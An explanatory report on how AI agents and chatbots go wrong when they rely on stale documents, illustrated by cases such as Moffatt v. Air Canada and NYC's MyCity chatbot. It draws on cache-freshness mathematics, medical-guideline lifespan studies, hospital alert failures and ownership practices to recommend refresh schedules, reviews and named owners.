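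Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In February 2024, the tribunal found in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* that the airline had negligently misled Moffatt and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

The chatbot's answer could have come from an old policy, since it named a form and an exact deadline, as a real rule would. But somebody could also have written the answer incorrectly, or the software could have combined two correct rules into a false one. The tribunal didn't need to decide between these explanations, and noted that Air Canada had given it no information about the nature of the chatbot. Moffatt's conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have used prewritten answers instead of a language model.

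Earlier versions of the airline's bereavement page could help show whether the chatbot's answer was outdated. If Air Canada had once accepted applications after travel, the answer was probably left over from that time. Otherwise, it was never correct. Even without knowing the cause, anyone who followed the chatbot's link could see that the page contradicted its answer.

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to answer questions from business owners, using Microsoft's AI services and information from the city's business website. In March 2024, The Markup, a news organisation that covers technology, found that the chatbot was advising people to break the law.

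Comparing the chatbot's answers with the history of the law gives some idea of whether they were stale:

| What the chatbot told users | Whether it had once been correct |
|---|---|
| Shops may refuse cash | Yes, until a city law took effect in November 2020 |
| Landlords may refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers | In many cases, until a city law of 2008 |
| Employers may take a share of workers' tips | Not for decades |

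The answer about cash could have come from an outdated page or from the old rule in the model's training data. The answer about vouchers would need a source at least 15 years old, which is possible but less likely on a website for current businesses. The answer about tips looks like an error unrelated to outdated information. The three answers probably don't share a single cause, so replacing old pages might have fixed only the first.

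Outdated information is only an assumed cause, even for the chatbot's answer about cash. The Markup compared the chatbot's advice with the law but didn't trace the advice to an outdated page, which would require a record of the passages the software retrieved for each question. City lawyers could have caught these errors without such a record by asking the chatbot about well-known rules before the launch.

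Customers could easily mistake an invented rule for an outdated one, because neither is in force and only the company can check whether the rule ever existed. In April 2025, customers of Cursor, a coding tool, were logged out when they switched computers. An AI support agent told one of them that each subscription covered only one device. A co-founder of the company then wrote that there was no such policy and that the agent had given an incorrect answer.

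### How often this happens

No reliable figure exists for how often stale information causes agents to fail. Surveys of companies, such as the software company Dataiku's 2026 poll of chief information officers, don't separate stale information from other causes. For example, an article by Cawley (2026) is headlined *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*, but an agent could "go rogue" because of an old document, an invented rule, a bad instruction or an attack, and many companies wouldn't know which.

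Public collections of incidents have a different weakness. The AI Incident Database, for example, relies largely on news reports and on people submitting cases. For a stale document to appear there as a cause, somebody has to notice the error, trace it to the document and make it public. If $N$ errors occur, the expected number of published cases is

$$N \times p_{\text{noticed}} \times p_{\text{traced}} \times p_{\text{published}}$$

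where each probability applies to the errors that passed the step before. Suppose people notice 30% of errors, trace 20% of those to outdated information, and publish 10% of the traced cases. Then 1,000 errors would produce six published cases. If they published only 1%, the same six cases would represent 10,000 errors. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Published cases probably misrepresent how common each fault is. Amazon's wiki and the Minab database entry were both outdated sources, which tend to remain until somebody investigates. An outdated copy may disappear at the next refresh, before anyone looks. An expired reading is even harder to find, because the logged lookup was correct at the time. These last two faults could be just as common as outdated sources and still rarely appear in the news.

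Severe incidents are also more likely to be published. Several newsrooms covered the Minab strike for months because so many children died. When the financial institution's agent kept demanding an unnecessary identity check, applicants probably took it for a normal requirement. A shop that wrongly refuses a few refunds may never learn of the mistake.

The experiments measure how often a model goes wrong after it receives an outdated document, but not how often agents receive one in ordinary work. A company could use its own records to estimate how often its agent relies on outdated information, by taking a random sample of the agent's actions and checking whether each fact the agent relied on was true at the time. If 12 of 400 actions relied on something stale, the estimated rate would be 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.7% to 5.2%. The sample has to include actions that nobody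 complained about, because surveys and news reports miss the errors among them.

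## How often to refresh copies and review sources

Keeping an agent's information current requires both refreshing copies and reviewing sources. A refresh copies the source again so that the index or cache matches it, and software can usually do this every night using few resources. A review checks whether the source is still true, which takes longer and usually requires a person who knows the subject. A refresh can't correct an outdated source, so refreshes and reviews need separate schedules.

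### How long a copy stays current

Suppose a source changes at random, at an average rate of $r$ changes a day, and software refreshes the copy every $T$ days. The copy matches the source just after a refresh. It still matches $t$ days later only if no change has happened in the meantime, which has a probability of $e^{-rt}$. Averaging this over the whole interval gives the copy's freshness, the share of time for which it matches the source:

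$$F = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T e^{-rt}\,dt = \frac{1-e^{-rT}}{rT}$$

This formula comes from *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, Cho and Garcia-Molina's study of how search engines could keep their copies of web pages current. Freshness depends only on $rT$, the average number of changes between refreshes.

A copy refreshed every 30 days is current 92% of the time for a policy that changes every 180 days on average, but only 23% of the time for a price that changes weekly. Refreshing the copy of the price daily raises this to 93%.

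If a source changes much less often than its copy is refreshed, the copy is stale about $rT/2$ of the time, where $r$ is the rate of change and $T$ is the refresh interval. This is because the next refresh comes half an interval after a change, on average. Keeping a copy current 95% of the time therefore requires refreshing it about ten times as often as the source changes. Refreshing it only as often as the source changes keeps it current 63% of the time.

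Operators rarely know $r$ in advance, and counting the changes they find gives too low a figure, because two changes between checks look like one. If a share $p$ of the checks finds a change, a better estimate is

$$r = -\frac{\ln(1-p)}{T}$$

Suppose 9 of 12 monthly checks find a new price. A simple count gives one change every 40 days, but the formula gives one every 22. If all 12 checks find a change, the operator learns only that the price changes too fast for monthly checks to measure.

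These formulas assume that changes are independent and arrive at a steady average rate, and that each refresh is instant and complete. In practice, the lag between source and index adds to the stale time. Cho and Garcia-Molina tested the assumption of random changes by fetching about 720,000 pages from 270 popular websites every day for four months in 1999. Among pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely followed the predicted pattern. But daily visits couldn't show how often a page changed within a day, and four months was too short to study pages that rarely change.

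Company rules often change on fixed dates. Suppose a shop revises 40 delivery and returns rules every 1 January and refreshes its index on the 15th of each month. The formula predicts that the copies are current 96% of the time, which is about right over the whole year. But all 40 copies are wrong for the first two weeks of January, when many customers return Christmas presents, so the share of customers who get a wrong answer could be much higher than 4%. One extra refresh on the morning of 1 January would prevent nearly all of these errors.

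The formula also covers only whether the copy matches its source. If the refund policy document is correct 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of whether the copy is out of date, an agent with a monthly refresh finds the correct rule about 83% of the time ($0.92 \times 0.90$). A nightly refresh raises this to almost 90%, but exceeding 90% requires better reviews of the document.

### Dividing a limited number of refreshes

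A search engine can't fetch every page every hour, and a shop has a similar limit if each refresh costs money or each review takes an hour of a manager's time. Cho and Garcia-Molina proved that when items change at different rates, dividing refreshes equally among them gives a higher average freshness than dividing refreshes in proportion to those rates.

The table applies their formula to the shop's policy and price, with two refreshes a month to divide between them.

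| Division of refreshes | Policy: interval and freshness | Price: interval and freshness | Average freshness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 30 days, 92% | 30 days, 23% | 58% |
| In proportion to change rate | 401 days, 40% | 16 days, 40% | 40% |
| Best possible | 50 days, 87% | 21 days, 31% | 59% |

Proportional refreshing makes both copies equally stale. The price gains 17 percentage points, but the policy loses 52.

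The policy does worse because a refreshed copy of a fast-changing item is soon out of date again. Cho and Garcia-Molina give the example of one item that changes nine times a day and another that changes once, with only one refresh a day available for both. At midday, there is a one-in-two chance that the slow item has already changed. If it has, a refresh keeps the copy correct for the remaining half day, so the expected gain is 1/4 of a day. The fast item changes once in every ninth of a day. Halfway through one of those periods, there is again a one-in-two chance that it has already changed, but a refresh then keeps the copy correct for only 1/18 of a day. The expected gain is 1/36 of a day, one-ninth of the gain from refreshing the slow item.

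Under the best division of refreshes, some items may get none. If five items change one, two, three, four and five times a day and the system can make five refreshes a day in total, the best rates are 1.15, 1.36, 1.35, 1.14 and zero refreshes a day. Using change rates they had measured on the web, Cho and Garcia-Molina predicted that a search engine averaging one refresh per page per month would have 12% of its copies current with proportional refreshing, 57% with equal refreshing and 62% with the best division. Equal refreshing therefore provides most of the benefit without requiring estimates of change rates.

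The best refresh rates depend on what the operator wants to improve. If the aim is to reduce how long copies have been out of date, rather than how many are out of date, the best rates for the same five items rise gently from 0.84 to 1.09 refreshes a day, and no item is abandoned. These calculations treat every item as equally important. Cho and Garcia-Molina's preliminary result was that an item twice as important as another should be refreshed more often, but not necessarily twice as often.

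If a shop's prices change too quickly for the index to stay current, the shop should remove them from the index and have the agent look them up in the live system.

### Recent work on refreshing retrieved information

More recently, web-crawling researchers have tried to use hints that a page may have changed. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) develops a method for hints that are sometimes wrong. It also notes a practical problem with an earlier method by Azar and colleagues (2018), which visits each page at its own fixed rate. The total number of visits varies from moment to moment, so the operator has to pay for enough capacity to handle the peaks.

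The closest work on retrieval is FreshCache, the caching system in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*. It groups questions by how quickly their answers are likely to change. For each group, it estimates a half-life, the time after which a page has a 50% chance of having changed. The half-lives were 16 days for company and policy facts, 15 hours for financial facts and news, and 3 hours for live scores and prices.

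FreshCache reuses a stored answer only while its estimated chance of being stale is at most 10%. For an answer of age $t$ and half-life $h$, the simpler version of the system estimates that chance as

$$1 - 2^{-1.5\,t/h}$$

The factor of 1.5 allows for answers going stale faster than single pages do. The estimate reaches 10% after about a tenth of the half-life. The system can therefore reuse an answer about a company policy for roughly 39 hours, but one about a live price for only 18 minutes.

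The researchers tested this in a simulation, using web pages fetched again up to seven days later. After 24 hours, 14.9% of the results reused by a cache with fixed expiry times came from pages that had changed. The rate was 3.3% for FreshCache's simpler version and 0.1% for a version with a trained model that also uses signals such as how often each website changes. FreshCache avoided 97% to 98% of searches, while the cache with fixed expiry times avoided 72%.

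The test counted any difference in a page's main text, including view counters, so even pages about history and definitions had a half-life of only 22 days. A small language model judged 396 changed pages and rated only 34.3% of the changes as affecting the answer. An operator who sets refresh times by counting edits may therefore refresh more often than necessary.

FreshCache shows that an expiry rule can reduce the use of outdated pages, but no agent acted on the results in its tests. No published study appears to have compared refresh or review schedules by counting a working agent's errors. A company could run such a test by randomly assigning documents to weekly or monthly refreshes, then checking a sample of the agent's actions in each group for errors.

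### Which items to check first

A stale fact matters more if many customers ask about it or if errors are expensive. Expected harm combines these considerations:

$$H = N \times s \times a \times c \times (1-q)$$

Here $N$ is the number of requests that depend on the fact, $s$ is the chance that the fact is stale, $a$ is the chance that the agent acts on the fact if it is stale, $c$ is the cost of an error, and $q$ is the share of errors that somebody catches before they do damage.

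With a monthly refresh, the copy of the refund policy is stale 7.9% of the time. If 1,000 requests depend on the copy and the agent always follows it, the agent makes about 79 errors. If staff catch a fifth of these, about 63 remain.

The table compares three items that the shop refreshes monthly. The chances of staleness come from the freshness formula, but the other numbers are invented. The agent always follows the document.

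| Item | Requests a month | Chance of staleness | Cost per error | Share caught | Expected monthly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle price, changes weekly | 400 | 77% | £2 | 50% | £308 |
| Refund window, changes every 180 days | 1,000 | 7.9% | £15 | 20% | £948 |
| Safety recall list, changes yearly | 30 | 4.0% | £2,000 | 0% | £2,400 |

The recall list causes the most expected harm, although it is the item least likely to be stale and the one customers ask about least. Refreshing it daily would cut the expected harm to about £82 a month. Refreshing the price daily would save only £281, even though it would correct far more answers.

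The estimate of 79 refund errors is probably too high, because it assumes that the change affects every request. When the refund window shrinks from 30 days to 14, the old and new rules still give the same result for a customer who asks on day 10 or day 40. If only a fifth of customers ask between day 14 and day 30, there would be about 16 errors.

An average can also make a rare disaster look acceptable. A shop may be able to afford £2,400 a month in small refunds, but it can't accept an injury caused by a recalled heater. For irreversible errors, a strict check before each action is safer than ranking by average cost.

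### Calendars, triggers, expiry dates and last-minute checks

Many organisations review documents on fixed dates. Shekelle, Eccles and colleagues (2001) point out in *When Should Clinical Guidelines Be Updated?* that scheduled reviews of medical guidelines may waste effort in fields that change slowly and come too late in fields that change quickly.

NICE, which issues health guidance for England, has scheduled reviews of its guidelines in several ways. Its *Principles of the interim surveillance process and methods* describes light checks 2, 6 and 10 years after publication and more thorough ones after 4 and 8 years. NICE has also put guidelines on a "static list" for review every five years if it expected little new evidence, but could still update them sooner. It has handled urgent matters, such as safety concerns and changes in the law, outside its normal timetable.

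These arrangements are old. An earlier version of NICE's *Ensuring that published guidelines are current and accurate* explained how to check more than 350 guidelines, but the page now only directs readers to a separate guide.

Updates can also be triggered by a change instead of a date. When someone edits the source database, software can re-embed only the changed text. The blog tianpan.co mentions a team that instead spent $12,000 a month re-embedding a terabyte of documents every week, though it doesn't name the team or give a source. A review of the source itself has to be triggered by something outside the document, such as a new law or a manager's decision. If nobody connects that event to the document, no review takes place, so triggers still need an occasional scheduled check as a backup.

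With an expiry date, the software withdraws a document unless somebody confirms that it is still true. A missed review then leaves a gap that staff can see instead of an old rule that the agent keeps using. The drawback is that many withdrawn documents will still be correct. If policies change every 180 days on average and expire 90 days after the last confirmation, about 61% will still be true when they expire ($e^{-90/180}$). Expiry dates make sense for a safety procedure, where a wrong answer is much worse than no answer, but less so for the shop's opening hours.

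Sometimes a source should clearly be withdrawn. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ, 2002) reported on 17 guidelines it had issued and recommended withdrawing almost half and adding information to six more. Only three were valid enough to stay in circulation unchanged.

When the software removes an expired document from the index, it should also remove older versions and leave a notice that no confirmed rule exists and that the agent should pass the case to a person. In the experiment by Devanathan and colleagues, agents that lost a current rule used a retired note instead.

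Checking a fact at the moment of use suits facts that change too fast for any schedule, such as stock levels, and a commit guard can stop an action if the fact has just changed. These checks work best inside a company's own systems. On the open web, a program can send a request to check whether a page has changed since the last visit, but in the FreshCache tests only 11.3% of servers confirmed that a page was unchanged, and the requests took 565 milliseconds on average.

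### How long sources stay true

Review intervals should be based on evidence of how long documents remain valid, but practitioners often give figures without any. For example, a post on tianpan.co assigns a "shelf life" of two weeks to technical reference pages, six months to compliance and policy documents, and one to two years to architecture overviews. The post gives no data for these numbers and doesn't define shelf life, which could mean the time until a few, half, or most of the documents are wrong.

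Medicine has better evidence, because researchers have used survival analysis to study when guidance goes out of date. The method estimates the share of documents still valid at each age and can include documents that are still valid when the study ends.

*Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines* (2001) assessed whether the 17 AHRQ guidelines were still valid. The researchers surveyed 170 members of the original panels, 71% of whom replied, and searched for new evidence. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and the evidence on the last was inconclusive. The study estimated that a tenth of guidelines were outdated after 3.6 years and half after 5.8 years.

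The recommended interval for reviewing guidelines was three years. According to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, this interval comes from the lower end of the uncertainty range, 2.6 years, for an estimate that about one guideline in ten is out of date after 3.6 years. Following this schedule therefore means accepting that about a tenth of guidelines may be out of date by the time they are reviewed. A company could likewise decide what share of outdated documents it will accept, and set a lower limit for documents that can cause serious harm.

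Systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies, typically stay current for a similar length of time, but more of them go out of date early. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007) followed 100 reviews of treatments until new evidence changed an important result or raised a concern that would affect clinical decisions. Half reached this point within 5.5 years, 23% within two years, and 7% before publication. Reviews on heart disease went out of date at 2.7 times the rate of others.

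The 7% of reviews that were already out of date on publication were so because time had passed since the researchers last searched for evidence. Only 4% of reviews went out of date within a year of that search, compared with 15% within a year of publication. A company should likewise measure the time between reviews from the day somebody last checked the facts, not from the date on the document.

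These results also show when the freshness formula doesn't suit sources. If guidelines went out of date at a constant rate, with half outdated after 5.8 years, a tenth would be outdated after about 11 months. The study found that this took 3.6 years. NICE reported a similar pattern in its guidelines, with 14% needing a substantial update after three years and about 50% after five. Whole guidelines seem to stay valid for a few years and then go out of date more quickly, so the first review can come fairly late and later ones should be closer together. Systematic reviews go out of date at closer to a constant rate, which would put 22% of them out of date after two years.

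Parts of one document can also go out of date at different rates. In *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024) studied 1,182 recommendations in 26 NICE living guidelines, which staff monitor continuously and update one recommendation at a time. Half of all the recommendations lasted at least 739 days, but half of those about drugs lasted at least 335 days. A company that reviews a 40-page policy as a single item could therefore check the stable parts too often and the prices or contact details too rarely.

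The study measured when staff updated or withdrew a recommendation, which can differ from when it stopped being true. Some updates only repaired a link or clarified the wording. The recommendations also didn't end at a constant rate. Half had ended by day 739 and three quarters by day 781, but at a constant rate it would have taken until day 1,478 for three quarters to end. Staff withdrew many of the recommendations on how to organise services, which may explain why so many ended together.

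Frequent reviews often leave recommendations unchanged. Turner, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *How frequently should “living” guidelines be updated?*, looked at 44 topics in Australia's stroke guidelines, whose staff searched for new evidence every month. Since 2017, the staff had added new studies to 40 topics but changed the recommendations for only eight, with six more revisions under way. In 57 assessments, experts who worked on the guidelines favoured monthly searches three times and yearly searches 17 times. *What could health technology assessment learn from living clinical practice guidelines?* reports that searches for the stroke guidelines are now done every three months, whereas teams working on COVID-19 guidelines searched daily at the height of the pandemic.

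The quality of the original evidence may help predict how long a recommendation lasts. Internal Medicine World Report describes a study by Neuman and colleagues of 619 strong recommendations in US heart guidelines. The next versions of the guidelines kept 495 of them, downgraded or reversed 57 and omitted 67. Recommendations based on several randomised trials were the most durable.

None of these lifespans applies directly to a shop, because medical guidance goes out of date when research advances, while a refund window changes whenever a manager decides. But the shop can use the same method on its own documents by recording when somebody last confirmed each one and when somebody found it to be wrong. If 6 of 60 policies confirmed in January are wrong by July, a review every six months would match the one-in-ten limit behind the three-year rule.

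People also have to be able to keep to the schedule. *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* (De Silva, Turner and McDonald, 2025) examined 25 reviews that the research network Cochrane had promised to keep up to date. By June 2023, 13 of them had never been updated. Six were due for an update every four to six months, but only one kept to that schedule. The 16 reviews checked for missing evidence lacked 119 relevant trials, about as many as the 118 they already covered. The review authors who were interviewed thought their conclusions still held, but they had no easy way to tell readers so. They blamed the missed updates on lost funding, editorial delays and the workload once their normal jobs resumed.

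## Who should own the information, and what evidence supports it

A review schedule works only if somebody has the job of carrying it out and the authority to change the document. Even a single refund policy can involve four roles:

- The source owner decides whether the policy is still true and can correct or withdraw it. In the shop, this is the manager who sets the refund window.
- The operator of the copy keeps the index or cache matched to the source, but can't judge whether the source is right.
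- The owner of the agent decides what it reads and what it may do, and answers for the refunds it pays.
- Somebody also needs the power to stop the agent at any hour, including a Sunday night when the others are at home.

In a small shop, one person may do all of this. In a large company, the roles often belong to different departments, and an error can last for years because each department assumes another is dealing with it.

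### Gaps between the roles

The owner of a source may not know that an agent reads it. Suppose a manager keeps last year's refund policy on the company wiki for reference. Staff know to ignore it, but the indexing software copies it along with everything else.

A reader may find an error but have no way to correct it. The analyst who noticed the school in Minab reportedly recorded it in a tool that didn't feed the official target database. Coding agents tend to work around a stale line in an instruction file without suggesting a correction.

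Owners also leave. If 15% of staff leave each year, about 28% of documents will have lost their original owner after two years. If each document also has a deputy, and the two people's departures are unrelated, only about 8% of documents will have lost both. A reorganisation that removes a whole team would break that assumption.

The tribunal in the Moffatt case held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's answer, so the customer didn't have to work out which department was at fault. Opinions differ more about who within a company is responsible. Gaetano (2026), in *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?*, reports that studies give a wide range of answers, including the chief technology officer, the vendor and the board. But whom people blame after a failure doesn't show whether naming an owner beforehand would have prevented it.

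### What hospitals learned from faulty alerts

The closest evidence on prevention comes from clinical decision support, software that checks patients' records against medical rules and alerts doctors. Like an agent, it applies rules automatically and depends on information that other teams maintain. The evidence is indirect because these systems mostly follow fixed rules, and a doctor can ignore an alert.

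*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) examines four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One involved an alert that reminded doctors to order a yearly thyroid test for patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. In November 2009, somebody changed the drug's internal code from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert, which still looked for code 40.

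The fault was hard to notice because existing patients kept the old code, so their alerts still worked. New patients had the new code, but their alerts weren't due until they had taken the drug for a year. The number of alerts then fell gradually as new patients replaced old ones. Wright discovered the problem by chance in February 2013, while demonstrating the system to other researchers, and the hospital fixed it the next day. By then the system had missed an estimated 9,774 alerts, although one patient could account for several.

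The researchers then plotted how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts appeared. They found that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped for 850 days after somebody accidentally added conditions to its rule. The edit was missing from the hospital's change log, and a separate automatic log had a fault, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened.

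The other two faults produced too many alerts, and users reported both almost immediately. One followed a software upgrade that put mammogram reminders in the record of a two-month-old boy. The other began when a drug classification service failed, and staff needed several weeks to find the cause.

Only the amiodarone fault closely resembles stale information, because the rule relied on a code that had once been correct. But the contrast between missing and excess alerts matters for agents too. If the shop relies on complaints to find errors, it will hear mostly about refunds its agent wrongly refused under an outdated policy. Few customers will report a refund they received only because the agent used an old, more generous policy.

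Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 senior medical IT officers at US healthcare organisations. All but two had experienced a malfunction. The table shows how they had found these malfunctions. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| How they found malfunctions | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Reports from users | 24 |
| Their own use of the system | 14 |
| Ongoing testing | 9 |
| Reports on how alerts were performing | 6 |

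The sample was small and not representative. At Brigham and Women's, the researchers found that users often knew about faults that were unknown to the developers and the people in charge of patient safety, who could have corrected them.

*Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial*, a more recent study, found a similar pattern of detection for eight malfunctions in a single alert for patients with kidney disease. The trial's researchers traced the causes mainly through feedback from clinicians and checks of patients' records. Most of the faults came from how the alert was designed or built, so better reviews of outdated rules wouldn't have prevented them.

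### What hospitals changed

*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examines a Mayo Clinic alert about patients who weren't under the right isolation precautions for an infection. In April 2023, around the time the clinic ended universal masking for COVID-19, staff began dismissing the alert much more often, although its logic hadn't changed.

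The clinic had a panel of more than 30 experts to review such problems, but none recognised the alert, so the researchers had to interview other staff to find out why it existed. Bedside nurses, many of them new, considered the task outside their job, so the masking policy wasn't the only possible cause. Al Wahsh and colleagues were also unsure who was responsible for improving alerts once they were in use. They recommended giving each alert a continuing owner, but didn't test whether this reduced errors.

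NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York, moved most of its outpatient visits to video in 2020. In *Giving Your Electronic Health Record a Checkup After COVID-19*, Feldman, Szerencsy and colleagues (2021) found that 10 of the group's 40 most frequent alerts weren't appearing properly in those visits. Many rules specified the type of visit and didn't include video. Rules that specified a clinic or medical specialty instead kept working.

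Before the pandemic, NYU Langone listed its alerts in a spreadsheet and reviewed them only when somebody thought to. It replaced the spreadsheet with software that can send each alert's owner a review request, which a committee can track. Feldman and colleagues described this system when it was just starting, so they couldn't measure its effect. A special investigation, not the new reminders, led to the repairs to the video alerts.

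Regular reviews don't guarantee many changes. For *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 22 staff at Brigham and Women's Hospital in 2023 and 2024. A team there met every month to review alerts that doctors almost always dismissed. The team then had to consult the committees that had approved the alerts, which were often reluctant to give them up. The hospital retired at most two alerts a month out of thousands.

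These committees had clear authority over the alerts, but their members worried that a patient might come to harm after they removed one, whereas the burden of an unnecessary alert fell on the doctors who had to dismiss it. An owner needs a reason to withdraw information as well as the authority to do so.

### A central team, the responsible department or a data contract

A company can make a central knowledge team responsible for listing documents, arranging reviews and removing old versions. *Recommended practices for computerized clinical decision support and knowledge management* (Ash, Sittig and colleagues, 2012) compares this work to running a library. The researchers visited seven US healthcare organisations and found that, without an inventory, organisations lose track of their decision-support rules as the collection grows. The best-organised sites reviewed their rules in regular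 cycles. But the researchers chose sites with good reputations and didn't compare them with less organised ones, so the study can't show how much the inventories helped.

A central team has to be paid and can slow urgent changes. It can find an old document but usually has to ask another department whether the document still applies. Khan and Schnipper were told that checking alerts against a new policy on contrast dye, which makes some scans clearer, had taken months. Staff had to contact several committees, some of which met only monthly.

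Alternatively, the department that makes a rule can own the document. The shop's manager knows first when the refund window has changed, so letting the manager edit the policy directly removes a delay. Maintaining the document takes time from people who have other work, though, and departments may publish conflicting rules or keep old ones because they wrote them.

A department can maintain its own information correctly and still cause errors elsewhere. The staff who changed the code for amiodarone may have had a good reason, but the alert depended on the old code. Maintaining the drug list more carefully wouldn't have helped unless they also knew who used it.

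Data producers and users can address this problem by agreeing on a data contract, which sets out what each value means, how often it changes and how much notice users will get. Software can check some of these terms. A contract could have stopped the hospital from replacing code 40 before every rule that used it was updated.

Producers and users both have to write the contract and keep it current, and producers may have to delay useful changes while users prepare. The contract also covers only the problems someone thought to include. For example, it might require the refund window to be a whole number between 0 and 90, but an outdated "30" would pass that check even if the correct value is now "14".

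*Operating an Agent-Driven Dataset Factory* (2026) gives a loosely related example of how data can work as promised while its users remain unaware of important problems. All 12 datasets it evaluated worked in prediction experiments, but a separate review raised eight concerns about them. The accompanying documents stated one of these concerns fully, three partly and four not at all. The study didn't test contracts between departments or measure stale information.

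These studies don't compare the three structures directly, but the hospital faults suggest a way to combine them. The department that makes a rule can judge whether it is correct, while a central team keeps the inventory and follows up on missed reviews. Data contracts are most useful where one team's change can break another team's system without warning. A small shop may need only a shared list and one manager with time to maintain it.

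### Code with a main owner

Software companies have studied ownership for longer, but mostly the ownership of code. Bird and colleagues (2011) measured it at Microsoft from the number of changes each developer had made. A common measure is the main contributor's share of all changes:

$$O = \frac{\text{changes by the main contributor}}{\text{changes by everyone}}$$

If one developer made 80 of the 100 changes to a component, its ownership is 80%. Bird and colleagues found that ownership was related to software quality, but later studies disagree about how strong the relationship is.

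*Governing the Commons* (2024) describes a study of seven open-source projects in which ownership was related to quality, but mattered less than the amount of code or the number of recent changes or developers. *U Owns the Code That Changes* (2023) describes a replication that found no correlation between ownership and defects in individual files after allowing for size. It also cites a study of nine open-source systems in which files with ownership above 85% had a lower risk of defects.

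Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that assigning an owner prevents errors. Difficult code may have low ownership, because many developers need to change it, and also contain more defects. Giving it a single owner wouldn't make it easier to write. *Code Ownership* (2024) points out that earlier studies hadn't tested whether enforcing strong ownership lowers the risk of defects.

The measure also records who edited the code, not who is responsible for keeping it correct. A manager who confirms the refund policy every six months without changing it would have an ownership score of zero. *Examining Ownership Models in Software Teams* (2024), a research review, found that researchers had discussed the ownership of nine kinds of software material and had studied code most often. Results about code are therefore only weak evidence for naming an owner for a policy document.

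*Software Engineering at Google* (2020) describes an early wiki at the company on which many pages became obsolete because they had no real owners. Google later moved important documents into the system it used for code, where documents had owners and readers could report errors. Some documents also show when somebody last reviewed them, and their owners receive email reminders to review them again. The book does not measure how many errors these changes prevented.

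### Legal duties to keep information current

EU privacy law makes organisations responsible for the personal data their agents use. Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires this data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Organisations must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay.

The GDPR's accuracy rule applies to the customer's address because it is personal data. If the agent's memory still gives Leeds as her current address after her move to York, the shop may have to correct it. A dated record that she lived in Leeds in January can remain accurate. The refund window isn't personal data, so the rule doesn't require the shop to update its refund policy, although consumer law may affect what the shop owes customers.

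The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for deployers, the organisations that use an AI system. Article 26 covers deployers of high-risk systems, such as many of those used in hiring or in assessing people's creditworthiness. They must monitor how the system operates and assign human oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. If they control the input data, they must ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

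Article 26 doesn't explicitly require input data to be current. A regulator could argue that an applicant's old income is no longer relevant to a loan decision, but that would be an interpretation of the rule. An ordinary refund agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

These duties don't yet apply to most of the systems they cover. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the law postponed the obligations for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Before the law passed, Agent Liability EU (2026) listed the Article 26 duties among those due to be postponed. White & Case said in the summer that proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation.

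Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation legally required to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. For example, a shop that uses one company's model and another's search index might have no record of which version of its policy the agent read. It would need to arrange access to such records before a customer disputes a decision.

### An ownership record for the refund policy

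An ownership record puts the people, dates and copies connected with a rule in one place. The shop's record might look like this after the change on 1 March:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Customers have 14 days to return goods |
| Validity interval | Refunds paid from 1 March, with no end date yet |
| Source | The live settings table |
| Owner | Customer service manager |
| Deputy | Store manager, with the same power to correct or withdraw the rule |
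| Last confirmed | 1 March |
| Next review | 1 September |
| Agents that read it | Refund agent, from the settings table; website assistant, from an index refreshed nightly; email assistant, from its instruction file |
| Error reports | A form that alerts the owner and deputy, who must reply within one working day |
| Emergency stop | Duty manager, at any hour |
| Missed review | Deputy takes over after 7 days; agents pass refund cases to staff after 14 days |

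The record should list both job titles and current names so that the shop notices when a post is vacant. The six-month review is only an example.

Suppose the manager extends the window to 21 days, starting on 1 June. The manager gives the old rule an end date and enters the new one in the settings table. The list of agents shows what else has to change. The refund agent will find the new value at its next lookup. However, the index needs a refresh, and somebody has to edit the email assistant's instruction file. Without the list, the shop could easily forget that file.

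Anyone can use the form to report an error, even if they can't edit the policy. An agent could also use it. For example, a refund agent could report that two documents give different limits, just as coding agents can be instructed to report conflicts between a file and the code. The agent shouldn't be able to change the policy itself, because its evidence may come from the outdated document.

Even with the record, a manager could announce a new limit without editing the source, and the next scheduled review could be months away. To prevent this, the shop could make it official policy that a new limit takes effect only once somebody has entered it in the settings table.

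The list of agents can also go out of date. If the shop's software logs which agents retrieve the policy, it can compare the log with the list and alert the owner when a new agent appears. The software may not log when an agent reads an instruction file, so somebody would need to search those files separately.

### When a review is missed

Naming an owner may not be enough to keep information current. The manager might ignore the reminder, the deputy might ignore the next one, and the agent would keep using the outdated information. There is some evidence for this concern. Cochrane's review teams missed many promised updates, and the monthly meetings at Brigham and Women's led to few alerts being retired.

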